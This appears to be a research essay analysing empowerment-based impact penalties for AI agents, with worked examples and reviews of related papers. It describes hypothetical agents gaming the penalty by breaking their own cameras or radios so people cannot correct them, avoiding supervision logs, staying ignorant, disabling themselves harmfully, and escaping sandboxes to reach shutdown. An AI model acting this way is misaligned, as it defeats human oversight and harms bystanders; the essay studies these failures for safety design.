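A penalty that continued after shutdown would remove the saving. In one of the test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an interruption can hold an agent in place until the end of the episode, but the agent still loses 1 unit of reward at every step, so being stopped saves it nothing. An empowerment penalty ends when the robot is destroyed, because it is calculated from the agent's current abilities and a destroyed robot has none. To keep penalising the robot by $2\beta$ per step after its destruction, the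 designer would have to add a rule that isn't part of the measure.

The result also fails if the agent has no way of disabling itself. The lowest score then belongs to the least empowered state it can reach, which may be harmless, such as the corner of a room. The argument concerns the policy with the best possible score, and training may not find that policy if the agent never happens to disable itself.

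A designer can't easily guarantee that no such action exists. Even without a self-destruct button, the robot might fall down a flight of stairs or run its battery flat. Penalising each of these separately would bring back the problem with the vase, since the designer would have to think of every way the robot could break. If the penalty uses observation empowerment, breaking the camera may be enough, even if the robot can still move.

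## Ways to cut the link between action and observation

A robot's command affects what the robot later observes through a chain of links. A motor turns the command into movement, the movement changes the world, and a sensor picks up part of the change. If the agent calculates its own penalty, there is one more link, in which it estimates from its model of the world how much its commands matter. Empowerment is the capacity of the whole chain, which can't exceed the capacity of its weakest link. An agent can therefore reduce its score to zero by cutting any link, but the effect on the world depends on which one it cuts.

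Csaky treats sensors and actuators as "bridges" that belong partly to the agent and partly to the environment. The direction a camera points belongs to the agent, while the lighting and any obstacles in front of the lens belong to the environment. Similarly, an agent chooses which software tool to call, but someone else grants the permission the tool needs. An agent can cut a bridge from either side. For example, a robot could smash its own camera or switch off the lights in the room. Both might give it the same score, but switching off the lights also stops everyone else in the room from seeing.

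### Why observation empowerment can't exceed state empowerment

State empowerment covers the links from the command to the world, and observation empowerment also covers the sensor. A sensor can lose information about the agent's actions but can't add any. To see why, let $A$ be the actions, $S'$ the later state and $O$ the observation of that state. Suppose the sensor works in a fixed way and the actions affect the observation only through the state. Then someone who already knows the state learns nothing more about the actions from the observation, so $I(A;O \mid S') = 0$.

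The information that state and observation together carry about the actions can be split in two ways:

$$I(A;S') + I(A;O \mid S') = I(A;O) + I(A;S' \mid O).$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so

$$I(A;O) \le I(A;S').$$

This result is the data-processing inequality. It holds for every distribution over actions, including the one that maximises the left side, so observation empowerment cannot exceed state empowerment.

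Csaky states this as a lemma for sensors without noise and proves it by counting, since a fixed sensor can't give more different readings than there are states to read. The two kinds of empowerment are equal only if the sensor can tell apart all the states that the best choice of actions uses. He discloses that a language model helped draft candidate proofs, but this inequality is a standard result and the derivation above is short enough to check by hand.

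According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), early work treated the sensor reading and the state of the world as the same thing, in effect assuming that the agent could see everything.

Observation empowerment is only a lower bound on state empowerment, so the inequality is more useful for maximising empowerment than for minimising it. An agent that raises its observation empowerment to 6 bits must have at least 6 bits of state empowerment, and therefore real control over the world, but an agent that lowers its observation empowerment to 0 may still have any amount of state empowerment. To limit an agent's control, a designer needs an upper bound on state empowerment, which the inequality does not provide.

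Both conditions in the derivation matter. Suppose a robot can't move or touch anything but can point its camera in any of four directions. Its choice of four views gives it 2 bits of observation empowerment, even though it can't change anything in the room. The inequality holds only if the camera's direction counts as part of the state. An agent that can write directly to its own camera feed violates the other condition. If it can display any of 256 test images there, it has 8 bits of observation empowerment without affecting the world. In both cases the penalty is too high for the control the agent has, which is inconvenient but probably not dangerous.

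### Breaking the camera first

The robot in the running example has a three-step job worth 10 units in a ten-step episode. Suppose it can break its camera instead of destroying itself, so its four actions are to move left, move right, work and break the camera. The camera shows the robot's position and its progress on the job, and the picture goes dark when the camera breaks. Each action therefore leads to a different picture, which gives the robot 2 bits of observation empowerment with a look-ahead of 1. After the camera breaks, every action leads to the same dark picture and the robot has 0 bits.

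But the robot can still move and work. If it breaks the camera on the first step and then does the job blind, its penalty is only $2\beta$ and it still earns the full 10 units.

| Plan | Total if the penalty uses observation empowerment | Total if it uses state empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job, then carry on with a working camera | 10 − 20β | 10 − 20β |
| Do the job, then break the camera | 10 − 8β | 10 − 20β |
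| Break the camera, then do the job blind | 10 − 2β | 10 − 20β |
| Break the camera and never do the job | −2β | −20β |

No other plan can score more than $10 - 2\beta$ under observation empowerment, because the robot always begins the first step with a working camera and can't earn more than 10. This robot does the job however large $\beta$ is, whereas the robot that could destroy itself gave up on the job when $\beta$ was above about 1.67. Raising $\beta$ gives this robot a stronger reason to blind itself without making it more cautious.

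From the second step on, the penalty is zero whatever the robot does, so it no longer affects how the robot does the job. If the shortest route goes through a vase, the penalty gives the robot no reason to go round it. The robot's state empowerment is still 2 bits, because it can move left, move right, work or leave everything as it is (trying to break a broken camera does nothing). Breaking the camera therefore does not reduce a penalty that uses state empowerment.

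The example assumes that the robot works as well blind as it does with a camera. Suppose instead that it succeeds blind only with probability $q$. Breaking the camera first then gives $10q - 2\beta$ on average, which is better than breaking it after the job if $q$ is above $1 - 0.6\beta$. This threshold is 94% at $\beta = 0.1$, but only 40% at $\beta = 1$. A high weight can therefore make a robot work blind even if it is bad at it, and it may well knock things over as a result.

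As with sleep and self-destruction, the robot does better with permanent damage than with something it can undo. A lens cap leaves it 1 bit of observation empowerment because it can still take the cap off. Putting the cap on at the first step and doing the job blind therefore gives only $10 - 11\beta$. If the robot also has a wheel counter that distinguishes moving left, moving right and standing still, it has 1.58 bits after the camera breaks, and it can reduce its penalty further by breaking the counter.

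Amodei and colleagues describe a similar trick as reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. A cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its vision so that it doesn't find any. Breaking the camera hides the robot's failures in that example, whereas here it hides the robot's influence, and the designer rewards the job according to the true state of the room. If the robot's own camera also had to confirm that the job was done, the robot would break it after the confirmation and score $10 - 8\beta$.

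A designer might try to stop this by adding a log of the robot's commands to its observations, since the log would still work without the camera. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then gives a different reading, so the agent's empowerment is the same everywhere. With this log, the robot in the example would have 2 bits of empowerment at every step under every plan. It would have no reason to break its camera, but also no reason to leave a bucket of water outside a room full of electronics.

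A ceiling camera would work better than the robot's own, at least if the robot can't reach it or turn off the lights. But the ceiling camera covers only one room, so the robot could lower its score by working somewhere else. As the designer adds cameras, the measure gets closer to state empowerment.

The same problem appears if an optimiser chooses the sensors in advance. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Klyubin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best) to place an agent's sensors. They scored each layout by the agent's empowerment minus a small penalty per sensor, so an extra sensor improved the score only if it added enough empowerment. If the search minimised empowerment instead, a design with no sensors would be best, because it would have zero empowerment and no penalty.

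### Why a blind robot can't take correction

A robot with a broken camera also can't see a person telling it to stop. Abel and colleagues call the influence of an agent's observations on its actions "plasticity", and measure it using directed information from observations to actions. An agent's plasticity is above zero only if, at some step, knowing what the agent has observed makes its action easier to predict. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what it observes has zero plasticity in every environment.

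Suppose a person holds up a red or green card with equal probability, and the robot stops if the card is red. The robot's action then carries 1 bit of information about the card, so its plasticity over that step is 1 bit. The card has to be uncertain because every agent's plasticity is zero in a fully deterministic environment. If the robot breaks its camera, both cards produce the same dark picture and its plasticity falls to 0.

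Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. In their example, two poker players, Alice and Bob, observe each other's actions, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment and vice versa. The result also applies to people correcting robots, though the paper doesn't discuss this. If the camera is a person's only way to influence the robot, a robot that breaks the camera reduces both the person's empowerment over the robot and its own observation empowerment to zero.

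They also prove that an agent can't have maximum empowerment and maximum plasticity over the same period, because the sum of the two has a fixed upper limit. Both can still be zero, so an agent with less empowerment isn't necessarily easier to influence. In their example, a mouse lives in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever fully controls the light. In the room at the other end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random. A mouse that minimised its empowerment over the next observation could go to the room with the useless lever, where it would also have the most new information to respond to. It could instead blind itself, which would reduce both its empowerment and its plasticity to zero.

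The robot in the running example might have a radio as well as a camera, so that a person could still tell it to stop. If the radio signals have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour, the robot can't influence what it hears, so the radio adds nothing to its observation empowerment and the robot has no reason to break it. But suppose the person says "stop" when the robot heads for the stairs and stays silent when it doesn't. The robot can then control whether it hears "stop", which gives it 1 bit of observation empowerment. It now has a reason to break the radio because the person's corrections respond to what it does, which is also what makes them useful. A switch that cuts the robot's power would still work, since it doesn't rely on the robot observing anything.

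### Cutting the actuators

If the robot ruins its motors and has no other way to act, its state empowerment and observation empowerment both fall to zero. It can then affect the room only through things it has already set going, such as a running tap or a subagent (a second machine that acts in its place).

The robot needs its motors for the job, so it must do the job before ruining them. This gives $10 - 8\beta$, the same as self-destruction after the job. A robot that could either ruin its motors or break its camera would have five possible outcomes, or 2.32 bits. Ruining the motors after the job would give about $10 - 9.3\beta$, assuming that the robot can't break the camera without them. Breaking the camera first would give about $10 - 2.3\beta$. So under a penalty on observation empowerment, the robot would break its camera and remain able to act.

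A designer may want an agent to give up only part of its control. Suppose a software agent can make one fixed change to any one of 64 files or do nothing, and its job is to change one particular file. It has 65 possible outcomes, so its state empowerment is 6.02 bits. If it gives up permission to change the other 63 files, it has two possible outcomes and 1 bit, and it can still do the job. Under a penalty on observation empowerment, however, the agent could keep all its permissions and reduce its observation empowerment to 0 by losing the ability to read the files.

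Giving up a permission lowers the score only if the agent can't easily get the permission back. If an administrator always restores access within two steps of a request, an agent with a look-ahead of 3 can still change any of the 64 files. Getting itself banned would lower the agent's score more.

A robot can also limit what it can reach by locking itself in a room. Having the key would add to its empowerment even if it never went out, so it might push the key under the door. This would protect the rest of the building from the robot, but not the contents of the room. If people also needed the room, locking it would be a side effect.

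### Removing options from the world

Minimising state empowerment gives the robot a reason to break a vase, though not to break its camera. Suppose the robot is on the open grid, next to a shelf with a vase on it. Besides its usual five actions, it has a sixth that works only from that cell and breaks the vase. With a look-ahead of 1, it has 6 possible outcomes while the vase is whole and 5 after it breaks, so breaking it saves 0.26 bits per step. With a look-ahead of 5, it has 102 possible outcomes before and 61 after, so the saving is 0.74 bits. As the look-ahead gets longer, the saving approaches 1 bit, because the robot can reach nearly all the final positions with the vase either whole or broken.

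The robot could reduce its empowerment by the same amount by moving away until it could no longer reach and break the vase within the look-ahead. With a look-ahead of 5, this would take five steps, while breaking the vase takes one. In a small room, the robot may not be able to get far enough away.

This result depends on how the designer describes the state. If the description records only whether the vase is whole, breaking it removes an option. If it also records the position of every fragment, and the robot can push the fragments around, breaking the vase gives the robot many new options and raises its penalty. The same detailed description would give the robot a reason to reduce how many things it can move, for instance by bolting chairs to the floor or gluing drawers shut. These actions may be less destructive than breaking a vase, but they are still changes that nobody asked for.

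A robot can also leave everything in place and make the results of its actions less reliable. If a lamp has two states and ends up in the wrong one with probability $f$, the capacity of the channel from switch to lamp is

$$C = 1 + f\log_2 f + (1-f)\log_2(1-f).$$

At $f = 0.11$ the switch carries 0.5 bits. At $f = 0.5$ it carries none, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whichever position the switch is in. Above $f = 0.5$ the capacity rises again, until at $f = 1$ the switch always does the opposite of what it should and is as useful as a working one to anyone who knows it is reversed.

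The noise can enter anywhere between action and observation. If the camera misreports the lamp half the time, the robot's observation empowerment over the lamp is 0, but the lamp still works. If the robot wires in a device that randomly flips the lamp half the time, its state empowerment over the lamp is also 0, and nobody else can control the lamp with that switch either. The robot has reduced its influence by making the room unpredictable, which is itself a large impact.

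Smaller amounts of noise add up along the chain. If the switch and the camera each fail 11% of the time, independently, the picture is wrong whenever exactly one of them fails, which is about 19.6% of the time. State empowerment over the lamp is then 0.5 bits, and observation empowerment is about 0.29 bits.

### Staying ignorant

The last link is the agent's estimate of its own influence. Salge and colleagues note that an agent that uses empowerment to make decisions relies on an approximation of it, which a poor model of the world can distort. An agent penalised for its empowerment benefits from errors that make this approximation too low.

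The earlier switch with two possible wirings is the simplest case. The lamp's final state is

$$S' = A \oplus K,$$

where $A$ is the position of the switch, $K$ is a bit that stands for the wiring, and the symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. As before, an agent calculates 1 bit if it knows $K$ and 0 bits if it has no idea. If it thinks one wiring has a probability of 0.89, it calculates 0.5 bits, the same as for a switch that fails 11% of the time.

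Unlike noise, the wiring stays the same, so an agent can learn it by trying the switch once and looking at the lamp. With a hundred steps left in the run, that knowledge could add as much as $100\beta$ to the agent's penalty, so the agent has a reason not to try the switch, or to delete the result if it has already tried.

This applies to more than switches. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a "context-free" form of empowerment, which averages the effects of each action over all the states the world might be in before calculating the capacity. In the switch example, this averaging removes the agent's influence completely. Salge and colleagues report that an agent with partial knowledge, such as knowing only that it is north of some landmark, has an average empowerment between the values for no knowledge and full knowledge. An agent that calculates its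 own penalty therefore can't expect to lower it by learning more about the state.

Ignorance reduces what an agent can do on purpose. Csaky proves that if the possible states of the world require different actions to reach a target, an agent that can't tell those states apart has no guarantee of reaching it. For example, an agent that doesn't know how a lamp is wired can't be sure of turning it on.

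Keeping an agent ignorant of what its actions do lowers its empowerment, but doesn't make those actions harmless. Suppose a robot has to open one of two unlabelled valves, one that waters the plants and one that floods the floor. If it knows which is which, it has 1 bit of empowerment over the result and can always water the plants. If it doesn't know, it has 0 bits and floods the floor half the time. The robot that knows therefore gets the higher penalty, even though it does less damage.

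A designer could avoid this by calculating the penalty with an outside model that includes the wiring and the labels on the valves. The robot would then have 1 bit of empowerment whether or not it knew which valve was which, so it would gain nothing by staying ignorant. This requires someone to have a better model of the world than the robot does. If the penalty relies on the robot's own model, training that model only to predict accurately does not push it to understate the robot's influence, but training it to raise the robot's total score does.

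### An experiment on a player's empowerment

The experiment closest to the proposal is probably one in which an agent minimised someone else's empowerment. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) wanted computer-controlled opponents that could adapt to changes in a video game without new instructions. They used a simple dungeon game in which the player and the opponent take turns and the player tries to reach a goal tile.

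At each turn, the opponent chose the action with the highest weighted sum of three quantities, all calculated with a look-ahead of 3. By default, its own empowerment had a weight of 0.5 and the player's had a weight of −0.5. The third, with a weight of 0.1, was its potential influence on what the player senses, which kept the opponent close enough to interfere. The opponent assumed that the player was equally likely to take any available action.

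Losing health might not change what a character can do within three steps, so Guckelsberger and colleagues made injured characters' actions fail more often. At half health, half of a character's actions failed. This actuator noise cuts one-step empowerment from 1 bit to 0.32 bits for a character that can only stand still or take one step.

The opponent found several ways to reduce the player's empowerment. On a platform surrounded by lava, it moved close to the player and blocked the player's movements. When it could push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When it could also heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but then healed the player just enough to prevent death. The player had too little health to get back to the platform, and the opponent kept its own ability to affect the player. With a lower weight on its own empowerment, the opponent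 let the player die. In another level, it stood on distant triggers to fire whichever turrets the player was walking past.

Nobody had programmed these tactics individually, so the experiment supports the idea that an agent minimising empowerment will use whatever the environment offers, even a seemingly harmless ability such as healing. But the study was qualitative and covered only selected situations, so it doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur. The opponent also had no action that damaged the player's senses, so the experiment didn't test anything like the broken camera.

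The main limitation is that the opponent was minimising another agent's empowerment. It had a positive weight on its own, so it dodged attacks and went to a recharging tile when its health was low. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) also looks at someone else's loss of empowerment, that of a bystander who loses it because an assistant is helping another agent. Neither study shows what an agent would do to minimise its own empowerment, though the lava level gives some indication. The opponent's own three-step empowerment was lower in the lava than on the platform, and lower still further out, where few sequences of actions would get it back alive. If it had minimised its own empowerment and ignored the player's, it would have had a reason to walk into the lava and keep going.

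## Why few bits of control can still mean large effects

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can choose between, not how much those outcomes matter. This would be a serious fault in the penalty even if a designer could rule out every way for an agent to disable itself.

### The button and the scribe

One of two counterexamples from Amodei and colleagues is a button that cuts the power to a million houses. An agent that can only press it or leave it alone has at most 1 bit of empowerment, the same as it would get from the switch on a desk lamp. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so replacing "lamp off" with "a million houses dark" doesn't change the result.

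Describing the world in more detail doesn't raise the agent's empowerment. Even if the state lists every house separately, the button switches them all together, so the agent still has only two outcomes to choose from, or one bit. An agent that can set 20 desk lamps in any combination has $2^{20}$ outcomes, or 20 bits.

Unreliable control adds even less empowerment. Suppose the button works only one time in a hundred. The channel from the button to the houses then has a capacity of about 0.005 bits, roughly a two-hundredth of the lamp's, but each press still leaves 10,000 houses dark on average.

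In the other counterexample, someone writes down everything the agent does. If the agent chooses among eight actions ten times in a row, each of the $8^{10}$ possible sequences produces a different written page. The agent therefore has 30 bits of state empowerment, the most that ten such choices can give, even though its only effect may be some ink on paper.

The scribe also makes the penalty insensitive to the agent's other effects. If one of the eight actions also cuts the power to the million houses, there are still $8^{10}$ distinguishable outcomes, so the agent's empowerment is still 30 bits. The agent can lower its penalty by getting rid of the scribe. If its actions otherwise lead to only two outcomes, this reduces its empowerment from 30 bits to one. A log that people keep to supervise a software agent would raise the agent's empowerment in the same way, as long as the state includes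 the log, so the penalty could give the agent a reason to avoid supervision.

### What a minimiser would give up

Suppose an agent runs a control panel. It can play any one of 100 songs, press a button that cuts the power to a million houses, or do nothing, and the effect of its choice lasts. With a look-ahead of 1, its empowerment is $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits. Giving up the songs would reduce this by 5.67 bits, to 1 bit, while disconnecting the button would reduce it by 0.014 bits. If the agent can do only one of these, and its objective is to minimise its empowerment, it gives up the harmless songs and keeps the button, because that reduces its empowerment about 400 times as much.

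If the agent could give up the songs and disconnect the button without losing reward, it would do both, since the button accounts for the whole remaining bit once the songs are gone. The penalty is least useful when the agent's job requires the songs. The agent then has to keep them, and the button adds only $0.014\beta$ to the penalty per step, or $1.4\beta$ over 100 steps. The agent leaves the button connected if disconnecting it would lose more reward than that.

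Adding one outcome to $N$ equally accessible ones increases empowerment by $\log_2\frac{N+1}{N}$ bits. The penalty for a dangerous ability is therefore smallest for agents that can already do many other things.

### How the encoding of actions changes the score

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) rejects empowerment for a different reason, calling it "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". The action encoding is the way the designer divides the agent's behaviour into actions. The paper introduces attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty on changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals.

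Empowerment depends on how much behaviour the designer counts as one action. On the open grid, a robot whose actions are single steps has 2.32 bits with a look-ahead of 1. If the designer defines an action as a pair of steps, the same robot has 3.70 bits. Giving one action two names doesn't change empowerment, because the best distribution over actions can give the duplicate zero probability.

A designer could fix that example by setting the look-ahead in seconds, but the score would still depend on how finely the commands divide up the results. Suppose a robot controls a water valve. If it can only open or close the valve, it has 1 bit. If it can choose any of 256 settings, each with a different flow rate, it has 8 bits. With either valve, the robot can flood the floor. A minimiser offered both would choose the valve that only opens or closes fully, even if a half-open valve would do the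 job with less water.

### Bits and the ability to reach goals

One response is to measure what an agent could achieve with its control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* compares a person's empowerment with their ability to reach their goals, in a setting where a robot decides which controls the person has. In its main example, the person has four possible goals and three steps to reach one.

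The robot can offer a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the person's goals. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, so there are $8^3$ possible series of outcomes. That gives the person 9 bits of control, but they can't reach any of their goals. The robot can instead offer controls that let the person reach whichever of four goals they have. The person can reach one goal at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 possible series and 3.70 bits.

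The paper concludes that a robot maximising the person's empowerment would offer the useless board. An agent minimising its own empowerment would make the opposite mistake by giving up the board and keeping the controls that achieve things. According to the paper, the language model Claude drafted the text and did the derivations, but these counts are easy to check by hand.

Low empowerment limits how many separate goals an agent can reliably reach, but not how large their effects are. One of those goals could be to black out a million houses. The paper derives the limit from Fano's inequality, a standard result that gives the minimum error rate when information is missing. With four mutually exclusive goals, an agent with 0 bits of empowerment can succeed at most 25% of the time on average, which is no better than chance. With 1 bit, the limit rises to about 81%.

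The two kinds of score often agree to some extent. The paper's simulation ranked the 50 states in each of 1,000 random worlds by empowerment and by a score based on reaching goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Agreement was more likely in these worlds because every outcome was a possible goal, unlike on the board of useless switches.

### Averaging over goals

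*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies which states optimal agents tend to seek. It defines a measure called POWER, roughly how well an agent could do on average across many goals, and argues that POWER captures control better than empowerment does. In one of the paper's small worlds, empowerment depends on whether the look-ahead is even or odd, so it doesn't converge as the look-ahead grows.

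Each goal is a reward function $R$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the designer chooses. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later reward counts. Then

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

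The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit when later reward counts almost as much as immediate reward.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two states and stay there, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With $k$ states to choose from and stay in, its POWER is $k/(k+1)$.

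This version fails the button test. A button that blacks out a million houses gives the agent two lasting options and a POWER of 2/3, the same as a desk lamp. On the control panel, disconnecting the button lowers POWER by about 0.0001, while giving up the songs lowers it by 0.32. The result for the scribe is also much the same as before. If every possible page has its own random reward and later reward is barely discounted, the $8^{10}$ possible pages bring POWER very close to 1.

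A different choice of goals corrects both results. Suppose the designer lists two goals for each house, one for it to have electricity and one for it to be dark, plus one goal for each song, and makes all 2,000,100 equally likely. With the whole panel, the agent can achieve any of them, so its POWER is 1. Without the songs its POWER is still 0.99995, but without the button it drops to about 0.5, so a minimiser would now give up the button. The scribe adds nothing to POWER because none of the goals involves the notebook.

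However, this works only because the designer thought of the houses. If the list leaves out the hospital's water supply, an agent may get no extra penalty for being able to cut it off. This is the same problem as with the vase, although a list of things people might want is probably easier to write than a list of everything that might go wrong.

Counting every state equally doesn't avoid this choice, because someone still has to decide what counts as a separate state. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* illustrates this by replacing a single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Even if the agent only counts sheep there, a large enough Dreamland offers more options than the rooms outside. One could reply that the agent would value all these states about equally, but then the number of states is no longer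 a good guide to power, and the same is true of the scribe's pages.

Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER for agents that don't know the best policy. They point out that anyone could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that everyone has the power to win. Their example has five final states, two of which the agent is very unlikely to discover how to reach. With the same random rewards, its POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the states and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. Penalising this version would again give the agent a reason to stay ignorant.

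### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power in bits but count goals instead of outcomes. They designed their measure for people, whose power a robot would try to increase. A designer could calculate something similar for the robot itself:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Here $V(s,g)$ is the probability that the agent reaches goal $g$ if it tries to, and $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that gives reliable success more weight. An agent that can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of control.

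Heitzig and Potham suggest choosing the goals so that each possible course of events fulfils exactly one. A blackout then fulfils one goal however many houses it affects, so the button is worth 1 bit, as it is under empowerment. The scribe adds nothing if the goals ignore the notebook, but is worth 30 bits if each possible page is a goal.

The preference for reliability makes sense when a robot is helping people, but it weakens a penalty meant to limit danger. With $\zeta = 2$, the button that works one time in a hundred scores only 0.00014 bits, compared with about 0.005 under empowerment.

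A designer could drop the rule that each course of events fulfils only one goal and use the overlapping goals about houses and songs. The table shows the results for the control panel, including the case where the agent has disabled itself and left the power on.

| Measure | Whole panel | Without the button | Without the songs | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 6.67 bits | 6.66 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
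| POWER, independent random rewards | 0.9903 | 0.9902 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| POWER, goals about houses and songs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Goals within reach, one per outcome | 6.67 bits | 6.66 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Goals within reach, houses and songs | 20.93 bits | 19.93 bits | 20.93 bits | 19.93 bits |

With the goals about houses and songs, both measures penalise the agent much more for keeping the button than for keeping the songs. The designer still has to choose the goals. Heitzig and Potham expect that language models could help derive them, in which case the penalty would depend on which goals the model included.

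### Why a disabled agent still scores lowest

A disabled agent has the lowest score in every row of the table, although rounding hides the small difference between it and an agent that keeps only the songs. It can achieve only what would happen anyway, such as the houses keeping their power.

If an agent can disable itself in one step and nothing changes afterwards, it has at least as much POWER working as disabled, whichever goals the designer chooses. For any goal, a working agent could disable itself and then collect the same reward as a disabled one, so the best it can do is at least as good, and so is its average over all goals. Turner and colleagues mention a distribution in which the only goal is to be in the dead state, which gives that state the highest possible POWER. Even then, a working agent that can reach the dead state in one step has the same POWER as a dead one.

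Turner and colleagues expect that optimal agents will tend not to break a vase straight away, because doing so reduces their options. An agent that minimised POWER would therefore still have a reason to break it.

The measure that counts goals within reach can make self-disabling more attractive than empowerment does, because it can be negative. Suppose there are four goals, each of which comes about by chance a quarter of the time if nobody acts. With $\zeta = 2$, a disabled agent scores −2 bits, so subtracting the penalty adds $2\beta$ to its reward at every step. A working agent that could reach any of the four goals with certainty scores 2 bits. By disabling itself, it gains $4\beta$ per step, twice as much as under empowerment.

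The experiments in *Conservative Agency* show the same fall in what an agent can achieve. When an agent ends an episode by reaching its goal, its ability to achieve each auxiliary goal drops to zero. AUP penalises this drop because it is a change, whereas a penalty on the ability itself would reward the agent for the drop.

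## Whether a disabled agent is a safe outcome

A disabled agent gets the best score under every measure of power considered so far. Someone could still defend the penalty, because it seems better for a robot to switch itself off when nobody wanted it to than to keep running when people want it off. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) take roughly this view of agents that seek their own shutdown. They call such an agent "fairly safe" but "not very useful", because it shuts down instead of working.

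This defence applies only to agents that are actually off, so the penalty must be on state empowerment. Under observation empowerment, a robot that had broken its camera but could still act would also count as disabled.

### When an ideal agent seeks its own end

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study idealised agents that no real computer could run. The simplest of them knows exactly how its environment works and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. They define death as the point after which an agent gets no more observations and takes no more actions. They allow the probabilities of the possible next observations to add up to less than 1, and treat the shortfall as the chance of death. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like a state it can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every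 step.

If all rewards are negative, staying alive is always worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as it has one. If rewards are never negative and the agent can still earn something, it never takes an action that leads to certain death. The reward for death stays at 0, so adding the same number to all the other rewards makes a difference to what the agent does, though such a shift normally wouldn't.

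An empowerment penalty can make the agent's rewards negative. Under the pure form, a working agent gets $-\beta E$ at each step and a disabled one gets 0, so the result for negative rewards applies directly. Under the practical form, it applies once the task reward falls below the penalty, as when the robot in the running example has finished its job.

A designer could try to cancel the effect with a bonus of 3 units for every step the robot begins in working order. At $\beta = 1$, the robot would then earn 1 unit per step after the job, so it would stay in working order. But it would lose 7 units if someone switched it off straight after the job, which gives it a reason to resist. It would be indifferent only if the bonus were exactly $2\beta$.

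Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent that couldn't destroy itself would do its work, but if it became clever enough to find a way to destroy itself, it would do that instead of improving itself further. Nobody would have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger the shutdown. They add that such an agent is itself a risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is "a significant design challenge".

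### Shutdown as a final goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get work out of such a system, the designers put obstacles between it and shutdown. If they are worried about hacking, for example, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe in return for completed tasks. The system then does the tasks unless it can hack the safe, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

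Proponents of shutdown as a goal argue that it is much easier to define than something like human flourishing. It also gives an agent less reason to keep checking its work, because the agent can't do anything more once it has shut down. An agent that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may go on counting, or make more to be sure.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, makes shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). The inner one is weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability could escape it and reach a simple off button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. For example, a public website could trigger the shutdown when anyone visits it, so an agent that gained unrestricted web access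 could switch itself off at once.

In both proposals, a shutdown is evidence that the agent has an ability its designers were worried about. A shutdown caused by minimising empowerment is not, because a robot can disable itself without any dangerous ability, for example by falling down a flight of stairs. The penalty therefore has the main disadvantage of these proposals, a loss of useful work, without the tripwire that is supposed to justify it.

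### Damage done by self-destruction

The penalty depends on how quickly the robot's empowerment reaches zero, not on what happens to anything else on the way. Suppose a robot with 2 bits of empowerment has finished its work at the top of a staircase with people below. Falling would disable it in one step, for a penalty of $2\beta$. Walking to a charging dock three steps away and switching off there would take four steps, for a penalty of $8\beta$. The robot falls on the people unless its task reward subtracts more than $6\beta$ for doing so, but the penalty was meant to remove the need to list such harms.

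An agent with more dangerous equipment could do much more harm. Goldstein and Robinson mention one that has access to a bomb and kills many people along with itself. An agent can also cause harm just by stopping. Conitzer describes a system that works well for so long that people come to depend on it, and then finds a way to shut itself down.

Failed attempts to disable itself can push an agent towards more drastic ones. Martin and colleagues show that an agent learning about its environment grows more confident that the environment is safe each time it survives a risk, since it can never observe its own death. Suppose a robot starts out thinking it equally likely that a fall wrecks it one time in ten and that a fall never does. After surviving 20 falls, it gives the first possibility a probability of only 11%, so it has a reason to try something more destructive than falling.

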